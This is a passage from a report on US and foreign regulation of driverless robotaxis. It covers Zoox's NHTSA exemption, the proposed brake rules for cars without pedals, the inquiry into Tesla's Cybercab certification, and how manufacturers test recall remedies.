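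Reports of how many cars Zoox may deploy look inconsistent but probably describe the same cap. Zoox had asked for no more than 2,500 cars in each 12-month period. TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* gives the annual limit in its text and the two-year total in its headline.

NHTSA granted the exemption because complying with the eight standards would have prevented Zoox from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. That finding is more about the vehicle than how it drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* reports that, according to the notice, "there are no performance requirements" for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and NHTSA cannot demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The agency could compare the Zoox's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no federal standard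 for whether the ADS brakes in time for a flood.

It tries to fill this gap with conditions. The exemption relies on Operational Authorizations, which set out how Zoox may run its cars and which NHTSA can expand or tighten as the technology changes. Baker Donelson lists the main terms:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
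- Zoox must report major hardware and software releases in advance, and send monthly figures on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order the whole fleet to cease operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

Zoox also has to report inappropriate stops on roads, according to Carrier Management (2026). These reports could reveal many poor emergency stops, but they won't show how well a car's reserve power works if the car has never lost a power supply. NHTSA would need a track test to assess the reserve.

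Zoox should also treat an order to halt the fleet as an instruction to finish or shorten trips and park. If every car brakes where it is, the fleet could block streets, as stalled driverless cars did during the San Francisco blackout, or a car could be left on a blind bend. Zoox should rehearse the order with passengers on board.

Standards for how automated cars drive are still years away. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, published in the Federal Register in 2020, described NHTSA's earlier publications as mainly about adapting existing standards to cars without manual controls. Six years later, the agency is still adapting them. It is also working with an SAE consortium on the first performance standards for automated vehicles, work that Axios reports will take about three years.

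### Brakes without a pedal

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for brake pedals and hand-operated parking brakes in cars designed never to have a human driver. The required stopping distances would stay the same. A car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres with cold brakes, and within 89 metres with hot brakes in at least one of two attempts, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

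The cold-brake limit implies an average deceleration of

27.8² ÷ (2 × 70) = 5.5 m/s².

On the cliff road, a car travelling at 40 km/h without steering had to brake at 6.3 m/s² or more to stay in its lane. A car that only just meets the federal standard would therefore leave the lane, so the operator needs better brakes or a lower speed on that bend.

The brake test measures stopping distance from when the driver's foot applies force to the pedal. In a car without a pedal, it would measure from when the ADS sends the electronic command, according to Crowell. This treats both kinds of car alike, since neither measurement includes the time taken to notice a hazard. But if an ADS takes an extra second to recognise floodwater at 100 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres that the test doesn't measure.

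Engineers would also have to decide what counts as full braking. The proposal leaves it to manufacturers to specify the full-braking command for their own cars. An assessor should check that the ADS sends the same command in a real emergency as in the test, because a car that stops well in the test could still brake too gently on the road.

As hot brakes fade, the ADS may automatically press harder to keep the same deceleration, and NHTSA has not decided whether a test should switch this compensation off. It would be best to test both ways, to measure how well the car stops with the compensation on and how much braking is left in reserve with it off. That reserve matters most on a long descent with a failed driving battery.

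The proposal addresses power failure mainly through the parking brake. Once engaged, the brake must stay on by mechanical means alone and hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope in either direction. Onboard systems must also be able to apply the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely entirely on an outside signal. These rules would keep a car without power from rolling away, but a parking brake cannot steer a car that is still moving.

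Passengers would lose the brake pedal without getting a standard replacement. NHTSA expects manufacturers to give them some way to make the car stop but leaves the method to each company, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the agency, in a footnote, declines to take a position on how the ADS should respond to a request to stop. NHTSA plans to address the question through its powers over defects for now and through performance standards later. A passenger who sees water ahead has no time to learn a new layout, so there is a good case for putting the same stop button in the same place in every car.

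AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle and police administrators, goes further and wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for emergencies and for first responders. Its argument is strongest when a fire crew has to move a stopped car. Even then, a brake pedal would not let the crew steer, and a by-wire pedal would not work without power. A standard way to release the brakes and roll the car may help crews more. NHTSA argues that passengers could also press a pedal by mistake and interfere with the ADS.

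The comment period closed on 26 August after a 30-day extension, according to The Brake Report. The existing rule applies until NHTSA issues a final one. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) describes the final rule as unlikely to take effect before 2028.

### The Cybercab's self-certification

Tesla certified the Cybercab as compliant with all applicable federal standards, without waiting for the new rule or seeking an exemption, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA announced an inquiry the next day, although its file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), gives 3 September as the opening date. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the cars, of which the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000.

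Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption, which would limit production when the company wants to build millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). But the brake standard requires drivers' brakes to work "by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has none. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standard under which the Cybercab complies, according to IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*. Tesla may have an interpretation it has not made public.

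On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. The agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary manual controls attached. The answer matters for testing as well as for the law, because brake tests in which a driver pressed the pedal would not show how the car stops when the ADS gives the command.

Tesla asked for an extra eight weeks and got until 30 October. It then answered but marked the entire public file as confidential, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its evidence is good. Tesla could protect its designs and still publish stopping distances, or the result of a test with one power supply disconnected.

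The fleet is growing. In November, Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, and invited selected customers to buy the car for $29,990. The inquiry was still open on 16 November, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026). Private ownership would make some emergencies harder to manage, because no depot would check the contactor or the backup battery before each trip. Tesla would have to build those checks into the car and prevent it from setting off if either part failed.

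### Rules outside the United States

Many other countries require approval before a new model goes on sale, so an assessor can demand tests first. Rules on emergency stops and manual controls vary among these countries.

| Rules | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The car must stop by itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over | Needed, because it covers Level 3 cars whose drivers can override the system |
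| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The ADS must reach a minimal risk condition without a driver | Not needed in fully automated vehicles |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car must deal safely with a person who fails to take over | Needed only if the authorisation relies on a person who can take over |
| China's national standard, from July 2027 | Sets requirements for when and how the car carries it out | Local rules also apply |

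Under Regulation 157, braking during the manoeuvre should normally not exceed 4 m/s², but it can be harder after a severe failure. That exception is essential on the cliff road, where a car without steering would end up about 2 metres off its path if it braked at 4 m/s². UN bodies have also developed a broader regulation for automated driving systems that combines a safety case with audits and physical tests.

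The EU rules go further than the American proposal by requiring that passengers have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. They also let a manufacturer register at most 1,500 driverless cars of one model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, a Vietnamese news report. Tesla hopes to build a million Cybercabs a year in Germany from 2029, so it would need a higher limit or buyers outside the EU.

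Britain measures safety against careful and competent human drivers. For floods, this is a stricter standard than the average driver would set, because a careful driver turns back from water of unknown depth. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the practical detail will depend on secondary rules.

In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires Level 3 and Level 4 cars to keep a manual driving mode. Only fully automated (Level 5) cars may leave out the controls, and when they run without a driver, they must stay in areas designated by the traffic police. A Level 4 robotaxi without a steering wheel would not meet these rules, however good its backup systems were.

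### Learning from recalls

Earlier in July, before the exemption, Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars on public roads because one had trouble getting through heavy smoke. Primary Ignition gives the recall number as 26E044 and reports no injuries. Smoke can hide the road from cameras and laser scanners, and often means fire crews are nearby and need the car out of their way.

The system worked well in this recall, because one car's mistake led to a correction for the whole fleet and smoke is now on the public record as a hazard. It also helped that the fault appeared while the fleet was small, which gave the manufacturer time to fix it before it became frequent. If 105 cars met heavy smoke once every six months, a fleet of 2,500 driving in the same way would meet it about every eight days.

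A recall usually begins after something has gone wrong, and filing one does not prove that the remedy works. Waymo's flood recall (26E026) still had no public final remedy seven months later, and Waymo's cars entered more closed freeway lanes after the June recall (26E035).

An assessor can check a remedy by recreating the incident with both versions of the software to confirm that the old version fails and the new one passes. If the old version also passes, the test has missed whatever caused the incident, so the new version's pass doesn't show that the remedy works. For the Zoox recall, the team should then vary the lighting, the wind and the density of the smoke, and also try steam and dust, because software that has learned to recognise one kind of cloud may still misidentify another.

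Other manufacturers should run the same test. When one company issues a recall, as Zoox did over smoke and Waymo did over flooding, the others are not obliged to check their cars for the same problem. NHTSA could address this by publishing each incident as a test scene, with the layout, speeds, weather and sensor conditions but none of the manufacturer's code, and asking every company to submit its result.
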